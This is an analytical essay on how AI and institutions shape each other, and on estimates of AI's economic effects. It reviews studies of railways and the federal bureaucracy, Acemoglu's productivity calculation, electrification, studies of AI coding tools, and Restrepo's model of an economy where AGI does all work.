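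The first part of this chain is convincing, but a share of trips measures only which cars people chose. Showing that governance also changed would require listing the rules on safety, fares and drivers' pay, and finding out who now enforces each. Hammond himself notes that traditional taxis often survive because they kept legal privileges, such as special access to airports.

He thinks cheaper monitoring could make the state larger or smaller. Regulators could write far more detailed rules, or compliance could become automatic and their offices could shrink. He expects power to move towards private organisations. If AI could detect lies almost perfectly, the Fifth Amendment would still protect an accused person from having to take a lie detector test. But an employer could secretly analyse a recording of an employee's face, which would make the law against compulsory lie detector tests very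 hard to enforce.

Part I contains a thought experiment about cheap glasses that let people see through walls and clothes. Hammond thinks people could get used to nakedness, put lead in their underwear and walls, or have the state inspect everyone's glasses. He writes that after the attacks of September 2001, Americans used all three kinds of response to terrorism at once.

Part III follows one scenario, in which the American government changes "minimally or not at all" while private organisations adapt quickly. Hammond calls this informed speculation for scenario planning. He criticises people who let one thing change and hold the rest fixed, but here he holds the government nearly fixed himself. The weak state he describes in the 2030s is therefore partly an assumption, as he acknowledges by calling it the default scenario.

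### Railways and the federal government

Hammond's best evidence on monitoring is *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem* (Mastrorocco and Teso, 2026), a study of the American federal bureaucracy. A government that cannot monitor its distant officials has to appoint people its leaders already trust, and the supply of such people limits its growth.

In 1851, the Treasury appointed eight appraisers to inspect customs houses, but distance was a serious obstacle. Mastrorocco and Teso calculate that an appraiser in the median district needed about 148 hours of continuous travel to visit every office and report to Washington. The railway network of 1890 would have cut that time by about half.

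They digitised 15,801 pages of official staff lists from 1817 to 1905, covering about 304,000 people. The number of federal employees in their data rose from 917 to 79,835. They left out the Post Office, whose staff filled 1,922 pages in 1905 alone, so their measure of federal presence misses what was probably the most familiar federal building in many towns.

Railways also made places richer, and governments like to have officials where there is more to tax. A simple comparison of counties with and without railways would mix this up with monitoring. Mastrorocco and Teso therefore estimate

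y_ct = α_c + γ_t + β log(T_ct) + δ_t f(D_c) + θX_ct + ε_ct

Here y is 1 if county c has at least one federal employee in year t, and 0 otherwise. T is the travel time to Washington, and β measures its effect. The term α_c accounts for everything permanent about a county, and γ_t accounts for whatever affected the whole country that year, such as a war. D is the straight-line distance to Washington, and its effect may vary by year. X contains the railway track inside the county and the county's market access, meaning how easily it could trade with the rest of the country, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain.

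Adams and Medina counties in Ohio illustrate the variation that remains. Neither gained any track between 1840 and 1860, and new lines elsewhere improved their market access by about the same amount. But in the 1840s, the journey to Washington shortened by 20 percent from Medina and only 4 percent from Adams. In the 1850s, it shortened by 48 percent from Adams and 33 percent from Medina. Differences like these across the whole country identify β.

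When log travel time fell by one standard deviation, the chance that a county had a federal presence rose by 10 percentage points, or about 32 percent of the average. The estimate would be about twice as large without the controls for railways and trade. Faster journeys to New York, Chicago and six other big cities had no such effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better connections in general.

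Mastrorocco and Teso estimate that if travel times had stayed at their 1820 levels, 404 fewer counties (a 24 percent reduction) would have had a federal presence at the start of the twentieth century. That is a large effect for a single cause, but about three-quarters of the counties with federal officials would have had them anyway, so the railway explains only part of the growth of the modern American state.

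The evidence that monitoring caused the effect is less direct. The effect was strongest in tax bureaus, where officials had the most opportunity for corruption. Where the journey to Washington became shorter, officials kept their jobs longer and fewer of them shared a surname with a colleague, which suggests less hiring of relatives. Mastrorocco and Teso accept that faster communication may also have helped Washington solve problems that local staff could not.

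The working-paper version of *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem* used the spread of both the telegraph and the railway, while the published version relies on railway travel times. The telegraph is the closer parallel to AI because it moved information without moving an inspector, so it matters which version is cited in discussions of AI. AI also differs from railways in who benefits. Railways helped a central government monitor its own officials, while AI is also available to those officials, to companies and to citizens who don't want to be monitored.

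The study is strong evidence that technology changed an institution, but it can't show co-evolution because Mastrorocco and Teso designed it to exclude the institution's influence on the technology. They also checked that travel time did not predict federal presence in the preceding decade. To show co-evolution, a historian would also need evidence that the larger federal government then changed which railways companies built.

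### When an office's categories meet a model's

AI can also change an institution by changing what its staff see. *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, centres on the "coarse-graining", a simplified representation of something complex that is meant to keep its important features. Prices, census categories and inflation figures are examples, as is a large language model (LLM), which compresses the statistical patterns of an enormous body of text. Farrell and Shalizi draw on Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who also studied administration, for the view that people need such simplifications because no mind can handle a whole society in detail.

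Every coarse-graining discards information, and the loss can cost somebody money. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners bought from farmers, then mixed just enough good grain into a poor batch to lift it into a better grade. The farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how, because the grading system looked like a technical matter.

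Offices already sort people and cases into categories, and an AI system sorts them again, differently. Farrell and Shalizi expect the combination to fix some faults and worsen others. LLMs can connect a file in a Nebraska field office with statistics from Florida that nobody had thought to compare with it. They are also very good at translating between jargons. The branches of the American armed forces use such different vocabularies that the Defense Department runs a programme to standardise terms. But some of these differences reflect real differences in how the branches work, and a smooth translation may hide them until an operation goes wrong.

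Unusual cases are a harder problem. Developers train statistical models to do well on average, which means accepting worse results in rare situations, and the model may give no sign that a case is rare. A caseworker who meets an odd case may rethink what the policy is for, whereas an algorithm applies the boundary it has learned, possibly with great confidence. Farrell and Shalizi cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner on public comments, which Hammond expects to flood American agencies. AI can group a million comments by theme, but it is weak at picking out the one that describes a problem nobody knew about. An agency that uses AI to process its comments might therefore keep up with the volume but learn less from the public than before.

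People also adapt to whatever their superiors measure. China's leaders have judged provincial officials by local economic growth, and the officials learned to manipulate the statistics. If the leaders turn to reports written by an LLM, Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to start shaping the documents that the model reads, and either side could gain the advantage.

They use these examples to argue against Bullock and colleagues, who suggest that AGI could largely overcome the human limits that Simon described. Part of their reply is that a computer can find the best policy once somebody has decided how much each goal counts, but that decision is the political question. In the 1930s, for example, the Work Projects Administration had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. This point about goals would hold however capable AI became. The point about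 rare cases depends more on how developers now build models, so it could weaken as methods change.

Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, has described bureaucracies and markets as artificial intelligences. His account and the "social technology" account both group AI with bureaucracies and markets, but they emphasise different things. Danzig's label draws attention to what people have learned from trying to control large organisations and whether it applies to machines, while "social technology" draws attention to who gains and loses when a new system comes between people. Farrell and Shalizi warn that people now talk about AI as if it had intentions, as they have long done with nations and markets, and this warning applies to both labels.

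Institutions may change in response to AI that does not exist yet. Soon after the 2024 election, one of the two writers asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal administration, whether firing many experts would harm national security. The person replied that AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to abolish most of the posts anyway. Farrell and Shalizi treat such beliefs as one of many causes of the cuts. Because an institution can change before the technology does, analysts cannot tell from the order of events alone which caused which.

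### Whether AI wears institutions down

Hartzog and Silbey base their pessimistic argument on "affordances", the features of an object that make some uses easy and discourage others. The shape of a mug, for example, makes it easy to lift. They think the affordances of AI harm institutions even when everyone uses AI as intended.

AI harms expertise because people who hand skilled work to a machine lose the skill, and an institution that depends on passing know-how from one generation to the next then has less to pass on. AI also speeds up decisions by removing the moments when somebody might object, and Hartzog and Silbey think institutions need those moments to adapt. Finally, people who deal with machines have less to do with each other, so they lose the sense of a shared purpose and the habit of working with colleagues they disagree with.

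Hartzog and Silbey concede that many institutions were already slow and fragile, and that removing AI would not necessarily repair them. They also discuss a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, who would allow AI in a bureaucracy if humans stay accountable, staff can verify the system's work, and managers keep it away from tasks where it would damage the bureaucracy's legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey reply that such safeguards fail when people are under pressure to make money or finish quickly.

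That reply is plausible, but it fits poorly with their claim that the harm comes from AI's design. Much of the pressure comes from institutions' budgets, deadlines and promotion rules. The same software might do less harm in an office that rewarded careful work.

Hartzog and Silbey draw mostly on sociological theory and other scholars' work on the harms of automation, with examples such as the use of AI to "streamline" government. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed their article for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, places it in "the prophetic genre". He admires its attention to how institutions work as communities with roles and rules. He also reports the obvious reply from Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, who asks what AI is supposed to be worse than. Perlman argues that the article describes institutions as they ought to work, but many people with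 a legal problem have no lawyer, and their alternative to imperfect help from AI is no help. Horwitz notes that Perlman's school promotes AI enthusiastically and that Claude helped to draft the reply. Readers may want to know this, but it doesn't answer Perlman's question.

Horwitz also doubts that institutional decline began with AI. In 2020, reporters at the *New York Times* attacked its opinion editor, and the publisher gave way to them instead of defending the division between news and opinion. Horwitz sees this as the same loss of respect for roles and hierarchy that Hartzog and Silbey expect from AI, and it happened before chatbots were in general use. He compares AI to an accelerant on a house already burning. If he is right, weak institutions may lead people to rely on AI, which then weakens the institutions further. A study that only found more AI use in weaker institutions would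 attribute both effects to AI.

A better test would copy the railway study. Researchers could find similar hospitals that received the same diagnostic system in different years, and compare how well their doctors diagnose patients on days when the system is down. If doctors who have used the system for longer perform worse, and the groups were equally skilled before it was introduced, the results would support the argument about expertise. Tests of the other two harms would be harder to design, because there is no obvious way to measure a court's capacity for dissent.

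In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, Marcus praises Hartzog and Silbey's article but wants the word "generative" in its title, because he thinks the criticism applies to current approaches and not to every possible kind of AI. Hartzog and Silbey define AI more broadly, to include facial recognition and automated content moderation, but they also limit their conclusion to current systems. If a different design would do less harm, it matters who decides which designs get built.

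### How institutions select AI systems

An institution selects AI systems when its rules or money change what developers can profitably sell. Liability law can do this without any judge or legislator intending it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company can read medical scans in two ways. The quick method costs $1 a scan and misses three tumours in 10,000 scans. The careful one costs $3 and misses one. Each missed tumour does $20,000 of harm. If patients bear the loss, the company saves $2 a scan with the quick method. If the company has to pay, the quick method costs it $7 a scan on average and the careful one $5. The liability rule therefore determines which method patients get, even though both are available in either case.

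Buyers influence how AI systems are developed through the specifications they set. Farrell and Shalizi report that the Pentagon's head of research and engineering wants staff to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. If the Pentagon buys systems for this purpose, developers will have a reason to make them interpret official doctrine consistently, but less reason to make them good at finding faults in it, unless the contract also requires this.

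Professional rules determine who may do a task and who must sign off on it. If a doctor has to sign every diagnosis, developers can sell her an assistant but not a replacement. An assistant that shows its evidence will save her more time than one that gives only an answer. Writers disagree about how long such rules will last. In Hammond's scenario, the medical and legal professions try and fail to protect their privileges, while Farrell and Shalizi expect established firms to use new technology to strengthen their position.

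Investors make the earliest choices about AI, because they pay for systems before anyone uses them. Farrell and Shalizi write that many founders and funders of generative AI believed in the "Singularity", a sudden leap to superhuman machines, and built their business strategies around it. An investor with that belief has reason to back ever more general models, even where a cheaper, specialised one would serve current customers better. It would be hard to prove how much this belief mattered, because general models have also sold well.

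The clearest documented case concerns political control, which was the aim of the 2023 Chinese draft rules that Hammond reports. Farrell and Shalizi, citing a 2025 report, write that developers train Chinese models such as DeepSeek to avoid direct answers about subjects like the Tiananmen Square massacre, and that this training is patchy but likely to improve. Here a state's demands affect how a finished product behaves. The case does not show the effect of the 2023 rules in particular, because a Chinese company would have had reasons to avoid the subject without them. Comparing models from before and after the rules, or versions for Chinese and foreign customers, would give better evidence of that effect.

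Farrell and Shalizi also suggest that the effect could return to the state, because officials who come to depend on models that avoid awkward subjects may fail to see trouble coming. Under Mao, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvest, the central authorities took grain based on these figures, and more than 30 million people starved. The famine shows the danger of false information inside a government, but nobody has yet shown that censored chatbots have misled Chinese officials.

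### Testing a claimed feedback loop

A claim that AI and an institution change each other needs evidence for each direction. It also needs to specify how long each effect takes to appear and whether the returning effect adds to the original change or works against it.

The arithmetic is simple if the effects are roughly proportional. Let a rise of one unit in the use of AI change the institution by a units, and let a change of one unit in the institution alter the use of AI by b units. After one trip round the loop, the original rise has produced a further change of ab. If ab lies between −1 and 1, the successive changes shrink, and the total settles at

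1 / (1 − ab)

With invented values of a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, the total is 1.25 times the original rise. If b is −0.4, because the institution responds by restricting AI, the total is about 0.83 times the original rise. If ab is 1 or more, the change keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. Because the loop's strength is the product ab, two weak influences make a very weak loop, so showing that each influence exists does not show that the loop matters.

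A forecast needs to include the full loop between AI and institutions only if it covers enough time for both to respond. If an institution takes two years to respond to AI, and developers take another three to respond to the institution, the institution's response won't affect AI for five years. A four-year forecast should include AI's effect on the institution but can leave out the institution's effect on AI. Developers can sometimes respond quickly, though. Farrell and Shalizi point out that companies retrain their largest models only at long intervals because of the cost, but can change a chatbot's hidden instructions quickly.

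| Claimed loop | From technology to institution | From institution to technology | Delay | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones and taxi regulation | Passengers switched; the transfer of governance is less certain | Plausible, since platforms now invest in predicting demand | About five years for the switch; unknown for the return | Probably reinforcing |
| Railways and the federal bureaucracy | Well supported | Excluded by design | Not measured separately | Unknown |
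| AI and the decline of civic institutions | Argued, with little measurement | Suggested by Horwitz | Unknown | Reinforcing, if both directions hold |
| AI and political control in China | Predicted, through officials' blind spots | Visible in DeepSeek's behaviour | Two years or so from the draft rules to the report | Could go either way |

None of the four loops passes in full. They may still be real, but a forecaster who uses one should label the missing part as an assumption. She should also check whether something else caused both changes. A court with a shrinking budget, for example, might buy translation software and relax its certification rules in the same year, and the two changes would look like a loop even though neither caused the other.

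## Estimating the economic effect

Economists who hold institutions fixed can estimate AI's effect on output from how much of the economy's work AI affects and how much it saves on that work. The best-known estimate of this kind comes from MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated as a working paper in 2024. Acemoglu concluded that AI would raise American total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years.

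### Acemoglu's calculation

His method uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving

Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 5 percent of all costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper (invented figures). The economy can then produce everything it did before with 0.5 percent fewer resources, which is 5 percent multiplied by 10 percent. This formula ignores the small extra gain firms might make by moving staff to other work, because the first moves gain almost nothing if workers were already in their most valuable jobs. It therefore suits small changes in an efficient economy.

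To estimate the share, Acemoglu started from ratings of occupational tasks by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which implied that AI could affect 19.9 percent of the economy's work. A study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues suggested that employers would find it worthwhile to automate about 23 percent of such tasks. To estimate the saving, he averaged the results of two studies. ChatGPT cut the time people needed for writing tasks by 40 percent in one, and an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff by 14 percent in the other. The average of 27 percent applies only to labour costs, which are a little over half the cost of the affected work, so the saving on total cost is smaller.

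19.9% × 23% ≈ 4.6% of the economy affected

27% × labour's share of the cost ≈ 14.4% saved

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66% gain in TFP

Acemoglu thought even this estimate was too high, because both studies covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. He expected AI to save less on tasks that depend heavily on context, and he lowered his estimate to 0.53 percent to account for them.

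Acemoglu also left some effects of AI out of his calculation. The forum post *Contra Acemoglu on AI* notes that he distinguishes four ways AI can raise productivity: automating tasks that people do now, helping people with their tasks, improving work that machines already do, and creating new tasks. His calculation covers the first two. He expected little from the third because AI mostly affects tasks that earlier machines did not take over. He warned that some new tasks would be harmful, such as designing manipulative advertising. He also thought that discoveries made with AI were unlikely to have much economic effect within ten years.

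In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's framework but read the evidence on exposure and savings differently. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68, about ten times his figure. The reliability of such an estimate therefore depends on the numbers an economist puts into the formula.

A table from an investment firm, Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), suggests where some of the disagreement comes from. It lists "limited reorganization" among Acemoglu's key assumptions, while several higher estimates assume broad diffusion or a shift of resources between firms. The table is a rough guide, since it gives Aghion and Bunel a range of only 0.2 to 0.4 points. Acemoglu's formula has no term for institutions. The assumption that they stay fixed comes from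 the inputs, because both productivity studies measured people doing their existing jobs.

### Electric motors in steam-age factories

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described what such measurements can miss. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts along the ceilings, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Builders stacked the floors to keep the shafts short, and managers placed machines where the shafts could drive them. When owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the engine with a motor that turned the same shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

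Engineers later gave each machine its own motor, which made the shafts unnecessary. Firms could then put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order the work was done. They could also stop one machine for repairs without stopping a whole department.

The change took about forty years. Power companies opened their first central stations in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not pass half until around 1920. Adoption was slow partly because owners were reluctant to scrap factories that still worked, and architects and engineers had to learn the new designs. Institutions also affected the timing, since regulated electricity rates fell relative to other prices from about 1914. Productivity growth in manufacturing accelerated sharply in the 1920s, and David linked roughly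 half of the acceleration to the spread of motors.

An economist in 1900 could have applied Hulten's formula to the electric motor. If power made up 3 percent of factory costs and motors saved a fifth of that (invented figures), the formula would have given a gain of 0.6 percent. That would have been a reasonable forecast for a factory that kept its drive shafts, but it would have missed the gains from moving to single-storey buildings. Electrification is only one case, and offices may reorganise faster than factories because they don't need rebuilding, or more slowly because staff can object.

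Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a new technology has to make complementary investments, such as training staff and redesigning procedures, and national accounts largely miss their value. In an invented example, a company with 100 staff sells $10 million of services a year, then moves ten people to redesigning its procedures and sells $9 million. Its measured productivity has fallen by 10 percent, although the ten people were building something valuable. Two years later, all 100 staff are back on ordinary work and sell $12 million. Measured productivity now looks too good, because statisticians never counted the redesign as an investment. On a graph, the dip and later rise look like a J.

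Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that correcting for such investments in computer hardware and software made American TFP 15.9 percent higher than the official figure at the end of 2017. Their theory is a good reason not to dismiss a technology because its early productivity figures are disappointing. But people can also use it to explain away any disappointing figures, since a technology that will never raise productivity produces the same early dip. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst needs evidence that firms are spending money on redesign.

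In *Power and Prediction* (2022), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb call a use of AI a "point solution" if it improves one decision without requiring changes to the surrounding work. For example, a bank might replace its fraud-detection software with a more accurate program. A "system solution" is worthwhile only if other decisions change too. Using an electric motor to turn a factory's old shafts was a point solution, but putting a motor on each machine was a system solution because it required a new factory. Many firms buy point solutions first because one department can approve them, whereas a system solution usually takes power or budget away from somebody.

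### One invented economy, calculated twice

Suppose that AI helps with 5 percent of an economy's output and saves 15 percent of the cost of that work, while every office keeps its procedures. Hulten's formula gives

5% × 15% = 0.75%

Offices then reorganise. Because they redesign whole procedures around AI, it now affects 20 percent of output and saves 30 percent:

20% × 30% = 6%

The share has quadrupled and the saving has doubled, so the gain is eight times as large, even if AI has not improved. The first set of figures would suit a budget for next year, and the second would suit a thirty-year forecast.

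The 6 percent is also less exact than the 0.75 percent. The formula is a first-order approximation, which means that it treats the affected share as constant while the cost falls. In reality, people buy more of whatever has become cheap. Economists measure how readily they switch by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If it is 0, buyers want everything in fixed proportions. If it is 1, they keep spending the same share of their money on each thing, and above 1 they spend a growing share on whatever has become cheaper. For an affected share s and a cost saving c, the full gain when σ is constant is

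[1 − s + s(1 − c)^(1 − σ)]^(1/(σ − 1)) − 1

with a limiting form of the same expression when σ is exactly 1.

| | Before reorganisation | After reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| Hulten's formula | 0.75% | 6.0% |
| Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | 0.76% | 6.4% |
| Constant spending shares (σ = 1) | 0.82% | 7.4% |
| Easy switching (σ = 2) | 0.88% | 8.6% |

The choice of σ hardly matters for the small change, but it changes the result by more than two percentage points for the large one. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi worked out such second-order effects for whole economies in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019) and found that they can be large.

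The formula also does not explain why 5 percent became 20, and better arithmetic will not fix this. The forecaster has to add her own assumptions about how firms reorganise, based on evidence about how quickly they change their procedures. She then has to subtract the cost of the change, because the 6 percent does not account for training, consultants or the months before staff understood the new system.

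### Software developers with AI

Software is the best place to look for evidence, because developers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. An earlier comparison was safer because a developer from the same period who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately.

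The researchers measured the effects of three generations of coding tools. Programs that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (recorded bundles of changes) by about 40 percent. With agents that write code alongside the developer, the total increase was 140 percent, and with agents that work unattended it was 180 percent. But developers worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the 30 percent includes no direct contribution from unattended agents, because those agents cannot release software themselves.

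The result of Hulten's formula depends heavily on which of these numbers goes into it. A developer who produces 180 percent more commits spends about 64 percent less time on each. If she produces 30 percent more releases, she spends 23 percent less time on each, a slightly smaller saving than the 27 percent that Acemoglu took from studies of much older tools. Progress in AI has made his figure look far too low if the product is code, but not if it is finished software.

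Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by weak links. Somebody still has to review the code, test it and decide to release it, and extra code is worth little while it waits. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows. To see what that means, consider a single stage in which code and human effort start at 1 and have equal weight (the weights are invented):

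output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent. Beyond the first doubling, better code-writing tools add little here unless the human stage also changes.

The estimate of 0.25 reflects the procedures teams used during the study, and a team that reviewed code differently might have a different elasticity. According to Eastwood, Demirer attributes the bottlenecks to workflows designed before AI and suggests smaller teams and more people at the final stages. An analyst who treats 0.25 as a constant for all software development implicitly assumes that institutions stay fixed.

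He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company that did change its procedures. In June 2025, its chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same in those months.

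Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase to AI. Their main estimate is a factor of 1.46, which excludes anything that affected the whole company in the same month. Starting to use AI added about 12 percent, and most of the rest came gradually as developers used it more. The size of the effect is uncertain because nobody assigned the tools at random. The simplest comparison gives an average gain of 42 percent over all months after adoption, while two methods designed for staggered adoption give averages of 14 and 18 percent, neither significant at the 5 percent level.

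Adoption raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, where the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also used more modern programming languages and tools, so the gap may not have the same cause as the small gains from putting motors in old factories.

The company's main reorganisation was in code review. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share that an AI program reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. In North's terms, the company was changing a rule about who must read code before it goes into the product. The change also created demand for a different kind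 of AI, the automated reviewer.

Developers did not have to withdraw faulty changes more often than before, which He and colleagues regard as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this measure would not detect code that becomes hard to maintain after three years. They also counted pull requests rather than releases or sales, so their study doesn't show whether the new review procedure removed the bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues found. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

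Companies have not settled on one rule for code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM, which tells its AI agents that humans must not review code. Other developers insist that a person should always decide what gets merged. An estimate of AI's effect on software over the next five years has to assume something about which approach will prevail.

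### From output to profits and prices

More output from one department need not make a company more profitable. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* found that 88 percent of survey respondents worked for organisations that regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 39 percent reported any effect on operating profit. The J-curve could explain this gap if the companies are still paying for reorganisation, but so could weak links, competition that passes savings on to customers, or AI that doesn't help much. These two figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and a company that reports "any" effect may have saved very little.

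Customers may not benefit from more output either. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions and found that more new products had appeared since mid-2025, but the total use of new products in their first three months had not increased. A growing share of the new products had almost no users. These products may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

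In a February 2026 essay, Justin Curl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that AI could make legal work much cheaper to produce without lowering the price of legal services. American rules restrict who may practise law and who may own a law firm, which keeps out companies that might sell AI advice at a low price. Litigation is also a contest, so when one side improves its brief, the other has to improve its own, and judges still have to read the briefs and decide the case.

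Suppose each side in a lawsuit spends $50,000 on drafting, and AI halves the cost of a page (again, the figures are invented). If both sides respond by filing twice as many pages, each still spends $50,000, and the judge has twice as much to read. An economist who measured the time needed to draft a page would put a 50 percent saving into Hulten's formula, but the clients would have saved nothing, and they might wait longer for a judgment.

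A court could respond by limiting the length of filings, and a state could allow companies to sell simple legal advice without a lawyer. Either change might lower prices more than a better model would. The licensing rules do have a purpose, though, since many clients can't tell good advice from bad. If institutions stay fixed, the best forecast for the next two or three years is probably that legal fees will fall much less than drafting costs. Over twenty years, the forecast depends largely on what bar associations and legislatures do.

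### When AI can do all the work

The calculations so far assume that people remain necessary for something. Pascual Restrepo, who developed the study of automation by task together with Acemoglu, drops that assumption. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what happens in the long run if AGI can do all economically valuable work. (He discloses that he belongs to an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic.) The amount of any task that gets done is

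X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power devoted to the task, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. Restrepo assumes that α is finite for every task, including therapy and plumbing, and that the total supply of computing power grows without limit.

He divides work into two kinds. "Bottleneck" work is essential to growth, and his examples include producing energy, feeding people and keeping order. "Supplementary" work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. Crafts, hospitality and even the work of judges may be supplementary.

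If only people did a bottleneck task, the rest of the economy would expand around them and their task would become ever more valuable. At some point it would pay to move computing power to it. The economy therefore automates every bottleneck eventually, though people may keep some supplementary work. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is now the economy's whole supply of computing power, H is the amount needed to replace all human workers, and A converts computing power into output. Labour and machines now add to each other's effect instead of multiplying it. Output grows as fast as computing power. If AI also does scientific research, output grows faster, at 1 + 1/β times the growth rate of computing power, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

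A worker in this economy, like the clerk who drafted letters alongside an AI system, still earns a wage because computing power is scarce. That wage never exceeds the cost of the computing power needed to replace her. Total wages settle at A × H while output keeps growing, so labour's share of income, H/(Q + H), falls towards zero.

That could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and all the world's computers together about 10²¹. For eight billion people, H is between 8,000 and 8 million times today's computing power. If computing power doubled every year (an invented rate), machines would need 13 to 23 years to match people, and labour's share could still be as high as half at that point. AI may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job, which would shorten the period. Even so, legislatures could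 rewrite many ownership rules before the share came close to zero.

Some of Restrepo's results depend on those rules much more than others. Imagine an economy of 100 people who each earn $1 in wages, while income from computing power totals $9,900. Labour's share is 1 percent. If one person owns all the computing power, she receives $9,901 and everyone else receives $1. If all 100 own equal parts, each receives $100. Output, wages and labour's share are the same in both cases, so a forecast that labour's share will collapse is not enough to predict inequality.

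| Restrepo's result | Does it depend on present rules of ownership? |
|---|---|
| AI does all bottleneck work | Not directly, but the law must allow AI to do it |
| Output grows with computing power | Only indirectly, because he takes the growth of computing power as given, while in practice owners must have a reason to invest |
| Computing costs cap wages | It needs competitive markets, whoever owns the machines |
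| Labour's share falls towards zero | It needs the same competitive markets |
| Workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI | Yes, if land or energy is scarce |
| Most income goes to the owners of computing power | Who those owners are depends entirely on the rules |

The result about workers' earnings rests on a thought experiment. People could set up a zone without AGI and earn what they used to earn. Competition would keep wages outside the zone at least that high, so nobody would need to set one up. But the zone would need land and energy, and the AGI economy would be bidding for both. Restrepo accepts that his argument about wages fails in this case. He replies that the total of wages and returns to land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But a tenant farmer might not gain, because rising land prices benefit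 her landlord. The reply also assumes that states keep enforcing ownership, an assumption Kulveit thinks economists rarely list.

Restrepo mentions two ways to spread the income from computing power. A government could redistribute it through a universal income, or treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and share the returns. Both are consistent with his equations as long as the supply of computing power keeps growing.

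A law restricting who may do the work would have a larger effect. A state might, for example, reserve one bottleneck task, such as authorising police use of force, for a fixed number of human officers. By Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck, either output would then stop growing or the value of an extra officer would rise without limit. In the second case, the computing cost of replacing an officer would no longer cap her wage, because replacing her with AI would be illegal.

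## Estimating how fast society will change

How soon AI's economic gains arrive depends on how long firms, courts and legislatures take to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor argue this will take decades. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they divide the path from a laboratory result to a changed society into four stages, and they think something limits the speed of each.

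### Four stages and what slows them

The path starts with invention, the development of new methods such as large language models. In slides presenting the Knight First Amendment Institute essay at a World Bank conference, Narayanan lists herding, researchers' tendency to crowd into one approach, as one of the speed limits. He also thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing real tasks.

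Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* (2025), an analysis of the essay, explains why that takes time. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed about three hours of training to overtake every human player. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because engineers had to repeatedly collect data on real roads and improve the software.

The next stage is turning a method into a product. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but a lawyer's work is different from answering exam questions. A product also has to be reliable. The software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it seemed accurate in internal tests. But in hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

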